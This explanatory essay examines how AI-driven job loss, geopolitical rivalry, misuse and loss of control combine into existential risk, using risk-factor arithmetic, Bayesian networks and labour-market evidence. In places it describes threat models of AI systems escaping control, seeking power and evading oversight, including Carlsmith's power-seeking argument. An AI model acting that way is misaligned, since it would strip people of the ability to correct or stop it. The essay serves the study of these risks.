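# How job disruption, geopolitical rivalry and misuse interact with existential risk from AI

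## The risks being compared and why they came to be treated separately

Some people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will eliminate jobs. Others fear that it will threaten peace between the great powers, for example by worsening a country's rivalry with China, or that criminals and terrorists will use it in attacks. Still others fear that humans will lose control of AI and could fail to survive as a species. Governments hear all these concerns at once, and a government with a single budget for AI would have to decide whether to treat them as one problem or four.

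Whether the four dangers affect one another matters for how the government spends its money. If they are independent, it can rank them, fund work on the worst first and then move down the list. But if mass unemployment makes war more likely, or fear of war makes developers careless, then spending on one danger changes the size of the others, and a ranking that assesses each one separately will be wrong.

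### Existential and catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a local population or the whole world. Intensity is how badly the group would be harmed: endurable if people can recover or cope, terminal if they cannot. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined it in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover more than extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that a collapse from which society never recovers would qualify,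 as would a lasting dystopia.

These definitions depend mainly on permanence. Bostrom classed both a major global recession and a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He classed as existential a virus engineered by a tyrant or terrorist, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) whose makers had given it the wrong goals. So the paper that founded the field had already separated the risks on the government's list, classing the closest equivalents of job loss and rivalry as endurable and those of misuse and loss of control as existential.

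Bostrom added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, still objects that he set the bar needlessly high and so relegated violence on a planetary scale to a lesser class. That objection concerns moral weight. A government facing linked risks has a more practical problem, because the definition sorts dangers by their final outcome and leaves out how the world gets there. A recession that everyone would otherwise have recovered from may still help lead to an irrecoverable catastrophe. Bostrom knew that dangers could build on one another, and he relayed an argument that two rival states with advanced nanotechnology would arm against each other until a crisis set off a terminal war. But his grid has no category for events that are steps towards a larger catastrophe.

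"Catastrophic risk" is a looser term that covers very large harm, whether or not it is permanent. Each study sets its own threshold, in deaths or money, so readers need to know that threshold to interpret a probability of catastrophe.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Another way to sort dangers is by how the harm comes about. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, started from the division most analysts then used, between misuse and accidents. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as by forging a video to disrupt an election. Accidents occur when AI systems cause harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Loss of control is an extreme kind of accident, in which AI systems act against their overseers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

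Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last link in a chain of causes. They compared AI with the European railways of 1914. On one well-known account of the First World War, which historians still dispute, governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all because their railway timetables interlocked, and this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. They call this sort of harm, which arises because a technology changes incentives and institutions, structural risk.

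Their clearest AI example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack by keeping enough weapons safe to strike back. If AI let a rival track its submarines and mobile missiles, the state would be less sure it could retaliate, and even with purely defensive aims it would have reason to escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons. They put job displacement in the same class, because AI makes it attractive to substitute capital for labour, and people lose their livelihoods without any malfunction or ill will.

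Structures such as market competition also affect how AI is built and used. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest treating the cause of an apparent accident like this as structural if one person behaving differently would not have reduced the risk much. A more cautious engineer at Uber might have left the brake on, but the next team would have faced the same pressure.

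Structural risks therefore overlap with the other two categories. The same event can have an accident as its immediate cause and structural conditions behind it. For example, a race between developers or states, in which each has reason to cut precautions to avoid falling behind, may be one of the causes of a loss of control. The scheme provides no way to divide the blame among these causes.

### Risk factors

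Ord supplied a way to put a size on such background causes. A risk factor, in his sense, is a condition that may not itself be an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely, or leaves humanity less able to respond. His main example is war between great powers. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview for a careers-advice organisation, he explained the measure with an imaginary button. Press it, and no great-power war can happen in the coming century. How far does the total existential risk fall? In symbols, with X for an existential catastrophe within the century and F for the factor:

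contribution of F = P(X) − P(X if F were removed)

Ord guessed that eliminating the prospect of great-power war would remove about a tenth of total existential risk. He put the total at one in six, so great-power war contributes about one in sixty, or somewhat more than one percentage point. These figures are one person's careful judgements and do not come from a model. They cover more than the fighting, because Ord reasoned that a world without such wars would cooperate better and build fewer weapons. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates only the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war, which it puts at 0.05% to 2% over the next century, a forty-fold range that shows how little is known about this risk.

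The measure puts risks and risk factors on one scale. Ord argued to people who study human extinction that asteroids pose a risk far below 1% per century. He said that someone who eases tension between America and China may therefore be working on something that contributes more risk than asteroids do, though his colleagues might not consider that person part of their field.

The contributions do not add up to the total risk, and their sum can exceed it. If a catastrophe can happen only when two great powers go to war and one of them releases an engineered pathogen, then eliminating either the war or the pathogen would prevent it. The full risk of that catastrophe is therefore counted twice, once for each cause. After one cause is eliminated, eliminating the other does not reduce the risk any further.

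Ord called his own idea of risk factors dangerous because it might draw people away from specific, neglected dangers and into worthy general causes that already have plenty of support. Almost anything that makes societies work better, such as good education, lowers existential risk a little. He guessed that climate change, as a risk factor, contributes between 0.1% and 1% to existential risk, largely because it would strain governments and leave them less able to deal with anything else. Mass unemployment could strain governments in the same way, so it may also be a risk factor, though its strength would have to be established with evidence.

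With both vocabularies to hand, the government's four items turn out to be four different sorts of thing.

| Danger | How the harm comes about | Relation to existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job disruption | Structural: firms replace labour with AI, with no fault and no ill intent | Endurable in Bostrom's terms; possibly a risk factor |
| Rivalry between states | Structural: AI changes what states fear, and their competition changes how people build AI | A risk factor; a war could also be the catastrophe itself |
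| Misuse | A deliberate act by a person, a group or a state | Usually limited harm; at the extreme, a direct route to catastrophe |
| Loss of control | An accident in its last step, perhaps with competitive pressure behind it | A direct route, if people cannot regain control |

Geopolitical rivalry is a condition that can contribute to events such as loss of control of AI, so a government that estimated the damage from each risk separately and added the estimates would count some disasters twice.

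### How the research divided

The fear of losing control to machines is much older than the field that now studies it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Irving J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s. Bostrom later made it systematic by arguing that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, good or bad, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Neither claim depends on what existing products do, so researchers could, and largely did, work by reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

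Another body of work grew out of deployed machine learning. It studied biased algorithms, the loss of privacy and self-driving car crashes, problems that had harmed people and could be measured. Kasirzadeh suggests, but does not test, two reasons why the groups separated. Those who worried about extinction mostly pictured AI as an agent pursuing a goal in an environment, whereas researchers on social harm looked at many kinds of system. The leading voices on extinction also often held philosophies, such as longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions), that many researchers on social harm found problematic or irrelevant.

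By the mid-2010s the two sides were arguing in public. Seth Baum (2016), a researcher on global catastrophic risk, reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in AI had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it a distraction from the real problems of existing AI. Whether it does distract is an empirical question about public attention. The separation outlasted the argument over timing. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about extinction, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI's social harms, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

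Job disruption and rivalry between states never fitted well into either the near-term or the long-term camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers listed autonomous weapons among the near-term issues and race dynamics among the long-term ones, although the same states compete in both. They also thought that the two labels had led researchers to neglect effects between the immediate and the very distant.

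### Attempts to bridge the split

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that researchers were wrong to see near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. Policies, research directions and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape what happens when AI is far more capable, so people concerned about the long term should pay attention to these choices now. People working on present harms could also use long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency planning.

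Prunkl and Whittlestone went further and criticized the labels themselves. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" mix four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. The answers can differ. Algorithms already in use could entrench an injustice for generations, which is a long-term effect of near-term technology, and Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in roughly that category. Mixing these questions had confused an earlier debate. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument had never required it to come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work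 on the danger already. Labels based on dates also have the drawback that a danger changes category whenever forecasts move it across the dividing line, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen used Ord's concept of a risk factor to propose a causal connection, in which existing AI can raise the risk of catastrophes from other sources. One path they describe involves international politics, where talk of an AI arms race discourages states from cooperating and encourages developers to skimp on safety. Their position paper identifies possible paths to harm but does not establish how much harm results from them. Kasirzadeh makes a related proposal, that smaller harms might accumulate until society can no longer recover from a shock.

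Others cared less about whether the risks were linked and more about getting the camps to work together. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a different dividing line, between people who build AI for its intellectual interest and people who care about its effects on society. He thought people in the second group could change the norms of AI research, support safer design and back policies that serve both time horizons, and that this would be more productive than arguing about dates. *Bridging the gap* borrows from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties agree on a practical step while still disagreeing about the reasons for it.

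### Three kinds of bundling

These proposals differ in ways that matter for the government with one budget. A government can bundle risks, meaning treat several of them as one, in its analysis, its budget or its politics. Bundling in analysis means making one assessment that covers the links between the risks, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map of causes is a start on one. Bundling in budgets means funding one programme of work, such as the shared research and policy that Baum had in mind. Bundling in politics means forming one campaign or coalition, and an agreement that doesn't require members to share the same reasons is a way to hold such a coalition together.

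Joint analysis of these risks and a joint budget for them need separate evidence. Joint analysis is justified if a change in one risk alters the probability of another, or if one condition drives several of them. A joint budget is justified only if a single programme buys more safety than separate ones would for the same money. Even if analysts showed that rivalry with China makes loss of control more likely, the government might still do best to spend on technical methods of control if it had no means of improving relations with China. Conversely, a laboratory that tests whether AI models can help build pathogens could also test whether they evade oversight, and sharing staff and computers would save money even if the two dangers were unrelated. Ord thought that risk factors were real but warned that acting on the idea could spread effort too thin.

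Campaigning on these risks together can gain or lose supporters, whether or not one risk contributes to another. A trade union and an arms-control group could back the same law on AI testing without sharing a theory of how unemployment leads to war. A campaign with a correct theory of that link might still drive away people who joined out of concern about jobs and did not want to hear about extinction.

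## How the probabilities of linked risks combine

A government that assesses job loss, rivalry, misuse and loss of control together must first choose whether to estimate the total expected damage, the probability of at least one catastrophe, or the probability of several happening together. People easily confuse these estimates because each could be called the "combined risk", but a link between two dangers affects each estimate differently.

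### Expected loss, any catastrophe, or several at once

Suppose a country faces two possible disasters: a cyberattack that shuts down its power grid and a financial market crash. Each has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade and would cost $100 billion. (These numbers are invented.) The expected loss from each is its probability times its cost, or $10 billion.

| How the two disasters are related | Expected total loss | Chance of at least one | Chance of both |
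|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | $20 billion | 20% | 0% |
| They are independent | $20 billion | 19% | 1% |
| They always happen together | $20 billion | 10% | 10% |

The expected loss is the same in every row. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how AI failures could spread, point out that expected losses add up whether or not the risks are independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The other two answers depend on how much the disasters overlap:

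P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the individual probabilities of two disasters stay the same, a positive correlation between them makes it more likely that both happen but less likely that at least one does. A finance ministry that could pay for one disaster but not two should worry about this correlation. Someone who cares only about extinction should welcome it when either disaster would be fatal to humanity, because humanity can go extinct only once and the correlation lowers the chance that it does.

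Sienicki and Sienicki's rule for adding expected losses applies only when the losses are measured in the same units over the same period and none is counted twice. It therefore doesn't work for expected deaths from a war and a loss of control over AI that could each kill everyone, because the sum can count the same people twice.

The calculations so far hold both 10% figures fixed, but a causal link can change them. Suppose a market crash would force the grid's operator to lay off security staff, so that the chance of a successful attack is 40% after a crash and 10% otherwise. The overall chance of an attack rises to 13%, the expected loss to $23 billion and the chance of both disasters to 4%. The chance of at least one disaster stays at 19%, because the link makes an attack more likely only after a crash, when one disaster has already happened. The expected losses can still be added, but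 an assessor who took the 10% from a study of cyberattacks alone would underestimate the total. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore say that each loss has to be estimated within the interacting system.

Job loss differs from the market crash because it is not itself an existential catastrophe. If it makes loss of control more likely, it raises the chance of at least one existential catastrophe.

### An invented example with two risk factors

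The numbers in this example are also invented, not estimates of any real risk. Suppose loss of control has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century when conditions are good. A race between developers has a 50% chance of happening and would triple that risk. Job loss has a 30% chance of weakening the institutions that oversee AI, which would double the risk. The effects multiply, so if both happen, the risk is six times as high, or 12%.

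The table shows the total calculated in two ways. In both, the two conditions have separate probabilities of 50% and 30%. The first calculation assumes that they are independent, so both hold 15% of the time. The second assumes that both hold 25% of the time.

| Conditions | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of these conditions, if independent | Adds to the total | Chance of these conditions, if correlated | Adds to the total |
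|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 35% | 0.7 points | 45% | 0.9 points |
| Race only | 6% | 35% | 2.1 points | 25% | 1.5 points |
| Weakened institutions only | 4% | 15% | 0.6 points | 5% | 0.2 points |
| Both | 12% | 15% | 1.8 points | 25% | 3.0 points |
| **Total** | | 100% | **5.2%** | 100% | **5.6%** |

If the conditions are independent, the risk is 5.2%, more than two and a half times the base risk. An expert who believed these numbers should put the overall chance of catastrophe at 5.2%, since that figure already averages over futures with and without a race. Adding more to that estimate to account for a race would count the race twice.

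Correlation raises the total only slightly, to 5.6%. If institutions weakened only in futures with a race, the total would still be just 5.8%, and if the two conditions never coincided, it would be 4.6%. Correlation raises the total only because the effects multiply. If they added instead, with the race contributing four percentage points and weakened institutions two, both together would bring the risk to 8%, and the total would be 4.6% however often the conditions coincided. To show that two risk factors are worse in combination, an analyst needs evidence that each strengthens the other's effect, not just that they tend to occur together.

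It also matters why the conditions occur together. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failures that spread from one system to the next from failures that happen together because they share a cause. In the correlated version of the example, weakened institutions might cause the race, because a government that cannot regulate developers cannot restrain them. A race would then have an 83% chance of happening if institutions were weakened and a 36% chance if they were not. Protecting the institutions would therefore also make a race less likely, and would cut the total from 5.6% to 3.4%. But hostility between two states might instead cause both the race and the weakening. Protecting the institutions would then leave the chance of a race at 50%, and the total would fall only to 4.0%. Both explanations fit the same table, so the government could not use data on how often the conditions coincide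 to determine which reduction to expect.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

If the conditions are again independent, we can measure how much of the 5.2% risk is due to each cause by removing the causes one at a time. Without the race, the risk would be 2.6%, a cut of 50%. Without the job effect, it would be 4.0%, a cut of 23%. Without the base hazard, meaning that AI systems could not escape control under any conditions, it would be zero, a cut of 100%. The three shares add up to 173%.

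Epidemiologists have dealt with this for decades. They divide the fall in risk by the total risk, which turns Ord's measure of a risk factor into a fraction:

attributable share of F = [P(X) − P(X if F were removed)] / P(X)

The shares overlap, as Ord's contributions do, because a harm that needs several causes counts in full towards each of them. In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described diseases as the product of "component causes" that are sufficient together but not individually. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a review of methods, repeats his example that drinking contaminated water causes cholera only if other factors are present. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that because causes combine in this way, the shares of a disease attributed to each cause separately usually sum to more than 100%. A heart attack that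 doctors attribute to high blood pressure can often be attributed to high cholesterol as well.

In the AI example, removing both the race and the weakened institutions cuts the risk by 62%, to 2%, although their separate shares add up to 73%.

Attributable shares can also understate a cause's importance. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) describes people who acquire two complete sets of causes for the same disease. They would still fall ill if one set were removed, so a true cause can appear to have no effect. Similarly, if a world were heading for both a fatal loss of control over AI and a fatal engineered pandemic, preventing only one would not save it, so each would have an attributable share of zero.

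Studying causes separately can also overstate their combined share. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two hazards and no worker exposed to both. One hazard doubles the risk of cancer for 20% of workers and the other triples it for 30%. The usual formula, applied to one hazard at a time, gives shares of 16.7% and 37.5%. These add up to 54%, but the two hazards account for only 44% of cases. Each share is too large because its calculation leaves the other hazard's cases out of the total. Separate teams assessing AI risks could make the same mistake if each divided by a total that omitted the risks the other teams were studying.

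Levine objects mainly to how people use these figures. A share describes what would happen if one cause vanished and nothing else changed, but real interventions rarely change only one thing. For example, persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect deaths differently from mass liposuction, even if both eliminated the same amount of obesity. A race between AI developers could likewise end because states signed a treaty, one developer won, or a war destroyed the chip factories. The 50% share in the example describes none of these cases. Levine also shows that a broad enough definition of a cause can make any share large. If children never get breast cancer, being over 15 "accounts for" 100% of cases. The 100% share for the base hazard has the same weakness, because it shows only that nobody can lose control of AI that cannot escape control, not how to build such AI.

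### The argument from a long chain of steps

Dependence also matters for a common argument against taking extinction seriously, which is that many things would have to go wrong in turn for AI to destroy humanity. Developers would have to build a system with harmful goals, testing would have to miss them, containment would have to fail, governments would have to intervene too late, and humanity would have to be unable to recover. If each step has a 50% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%, and adding more steps would lower it further.

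The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

This formula does not require the steps to be independent. If the first of five steps has a 50% chance and each later one has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five happening is about 20%, compared with about 3% if the steps were independent and each had a 50% chance. Each step could still have a 50% chance overall if it were unlikely to happen without the step before it.

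A common cause could produce dependence of this kind. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a race, and each of five safeguards fails 80% of the time in a race and 20% of the time otherwise. Each safeguard then fails half the time on average, as in the original argument. But all five fail together 33% of the time in a race, and 16% of the time overall. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which look separate may rely on the same institutions or infrastructure, so counting them is less informative than knowing what they depend on.

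Dependence can also lower the combined probability, because an early failure might alarm people into acting. If that alarm reduced the chance of each step after the first to 30%, the combined probability would be 0.4%. The true figure could therefore be much higher or much lower than an estimate that assumes independence, so the assumption is not a cautious one.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, forecast the arrival of AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, which ranged from 16% to 95%, and got 0.4%. They acknowledged that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", and named two errors to look for: ignoring other routes to the same outcome, and failing to update each probability on the steps before it. They believed they had avoided both. Some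 of their updates made transformative AI by 2043 less likely. They thought that advanced AI would make people fear for their jobs and rivals fear for their power, so they gave regulation and war each a 30% chance of derailing progress.

Their result does not cap the risk of extinction, however. They note that a very capable system could cause some catastrophes with a single exceptional act, such as designing a lethal virus, even if it were too expensive to replace workers.

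Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the method to existential catastrophe itself, with six premises about the period up to 2070:

| Premise, given the ones before it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Capable AI systems that plan and understand power become feasible | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
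| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises gives about 5%. He listed reasons why such estimates might be too low. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true, so they underestimate how much the later ones depend on them. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was already used to thinking in terms of six. He also noted that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, which could make an estimate too high. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

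Carlsmith described his product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. A chain gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe. If there were three independent routes, each with a 3% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 9%. Sienicki and Sienicki include a separate term for existential outcomes without a sudden catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. A chain that begins with a disaster would leave these outcomes out.

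The argument behind an estimate may also be mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) considers a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the true estimate is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. This correction matters most for tiny probabilities. An estimate of 20% could just as easily rest on a bad argument, and correcting for that might lower it.

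The sceptic is right that every uncertain step lowers the probability of that particular story, and that someone who finds a detailed story convincing should check each link. But neither the length of the chain nor replacing 50% with 80% shows how likely extinction is, since both percentages are assumptions. Settling the disagreement requires evidence about the conditional probabilities, for example about whether developers who miss a dangerous tendency in testing also tend to have weak containment.

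### Drawing the links as a network

A Bayesian network is a way of organising such probabilities. It consists of a graph, in which each node is an uncertain event and each arrow means that one event directly affects the chance of another, and a table for each node. The worked example with independent conditions looks like this:

```
mass job loss --> weakened institutions --> loss of control <-- race
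```

Each table gives the probability of an event for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose mass job loss has a 50% chance of occurring and weakens institutions 60% of the time when it does, which gives the 30% used earlier. Mass job loss needs one number, weakened institutions two (with and without job loss), the race one, and loss of control four (the risks of 2%, 4%, 6% and 12%). In the graph, job loss affects loss of control only through institutions, so these eight numbers determine the probability of every combination of the four events. An analyst would need fifteen numbers without the graph.

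Analysts can then use the network to update the probabilities when new evidence arrives. If mass job loss happened, the chance of weakened institutions would rise from 30% to 60% and the risk of catastrophe from 5.2% to 6.4%. Analysts also have to specify why they think weakened institutions and races are linked. One who thinks weakened institutions cause races adds an arrow from the first to the second and replaces the 50% chance of a race with two figures, 83% if institutions are weakened and 36% if they are not. One who thinks hostility between states causes both adds a node for hostility, with arrows to each.

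In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities depend on one another. They recommend adapting Bayesian networks to AI, along with other methods from industries such as nuclear power. Most of what developers publish measures what a model can do, which Touzet and colleagues regard as only an input to a risk estimate.

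Filling in the tables is the hard part. An existential loss of control has never happened, so the four probabilities in that node's table can't be estimated from past frequencies. The tables also grow quickly, and a yes-or-no event with ten direct yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 numbers. "Race" and "weakened institutions" are matters of degree, and experts who draw the line in different places will give different answers even if they agree about the world. Real influences often form loops, but the arrows in a Bayesian network cannot. For example, a race could speed up automation, the resulting job losses could weaken institutions, and weaker institutions could intensify the race. To represent such a loop, analysts have to copy the nodes for each year or decade, and each copy needs its own numbers.

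Analysts can ask experts for the missing figures in a structured way, and test those experts on questions with known answers. They can also use ranges instead of single numbers. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result varied from about 1% to 40%. Drawing values at random from the ranges narrowed the spread somewhat, but he noted that this missed some correlations. Someone who is too optimistic about one premise may be too optimistic about all of them, and independent draws let such errors cancel out.

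Even when the numbers in a network are poor, it can show which of them matter most. In the worked example, the risk stays between 4.6% and 5.8% whatever the correlation between the race and weakened institutions. The risk would be 2.6% if the base hazard were 1% instead of 2%, and 10.4% if the base hazard were 4%. An analyst with these beliefs would learn more by studying how hard AI is to control than by measuring how often races and weak institutions coincide.

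## How job loss could raise or lower catastrophic risk

In the worked example, mass job loss raised catastrophic risk by weakening the institutions that oversee AI. Researchers have also proposed that people would lose bargaining power once employers and governments no longer needed their work, and that firms competing to automate would hand decisions to AI until nobody was really checking what it did. All three routes begin with AI doing work that people used to do, so it matters how much of that work AI has already taken over.

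### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). With data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

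Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no evidence of job losses across the economy.

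They don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The main rival explanation is remote work. Jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home, so a study of either one may pick up the effect of the other. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed exposure to AI and to remote work separately, a large increase in either (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

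Other evidence also suggests that AI may not explain young workers' difficulty finding jobs. The economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring seemed to start falling about six months before ChatGPT came out (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). The same article reports a New York Federal Reserve analysis, which found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that could be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in remote-work occupations but no consistent pay penalty in AI-exposed ones, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

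Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists after they control for remote work, partly using data that Lambert and Schindler gave them. They add that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen well below it. The disagreement remains unresolved, partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the number of young people employed, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of hiring.

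Studies of unemployment and job advertisements are less alarming. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American college graduates. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll figures, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead is not unemployed. Rost and Stephany also cite a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell in AI-exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

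The latest American figures are just as mixed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The rate fell partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. In the first eleven months of the year, employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The figure for all of 2025 was 54,836, according to IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). These counts rely on the reasons employers gave for planned cuts, and they exclude people whom firms never hired. They also vary widely by month, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

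Mass job loss has not begun, but much larger losses may lie ahead. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers over a decade and warns that a recession could speed this up, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). That figure includes many people who would find other jobs. So far, there is good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter some occupations, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

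### From lost income to weaker government

The most familiar way job loss could raise catastrophic risk is through politics. Workers displaced by AI lose income and status and turn against the parties in power. Governments become weaker or more erratic, and one of them fails to prevent a catastrophe that a stronger government would have stopped. There is evidence for the early steps.

Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 Americans who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs* reports that from 2025 the workers most likely to have lost their jobs to AI searched about a month longer than other laid-off workers, and were about ten percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. The survey had no question about whether AI had caused the layoff, so the bank inferred this from the person's occupation, how widely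 the industry used AI and whether the employer had eliminated the position. It found no significant difference between the two groups for layoffs before 2023, which makes the inference more credible, but the estimate is still indirect.

To study how lost income affects politics, researchers have to rely on earlier shocks, the best-studied of which is the growth of Chinese imports after 2000. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared American districts whose industries competed heavily with Chinese goods with districts whose industries did not. Because imports might also rise when a local industry declines for other reasons, they used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's own growth. The exposed places became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and to vote Republican for president.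 Moderate Democrats lost ground to conservative Republicans in mostly white areas and to liberal Democrats in areas where minorities were the majority. In a companion note, they calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, the Democrats would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in the 2016 presidential election.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, found the same pattern for automation. Support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in local labour markets where firms had installed more industrial robots, after allowing for trade. They calculated that the same three states would have gone to Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election. Both calculations can be right, because each state was decided by less than one percentage point, so any of several causes could have changed the result even if it moved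 only a few voters.

In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, because regional comparisons can't show whether the people who changed their votes were the ones whose jobs were at risk. They measured each person's exposure by estimating which job that person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily robots could do that job, and how fast the country was installing robots. They didn't rely on current occupation because automation may already have pushed someone out of a factory and into a warehouse. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after accounting for their cultural attitudes.

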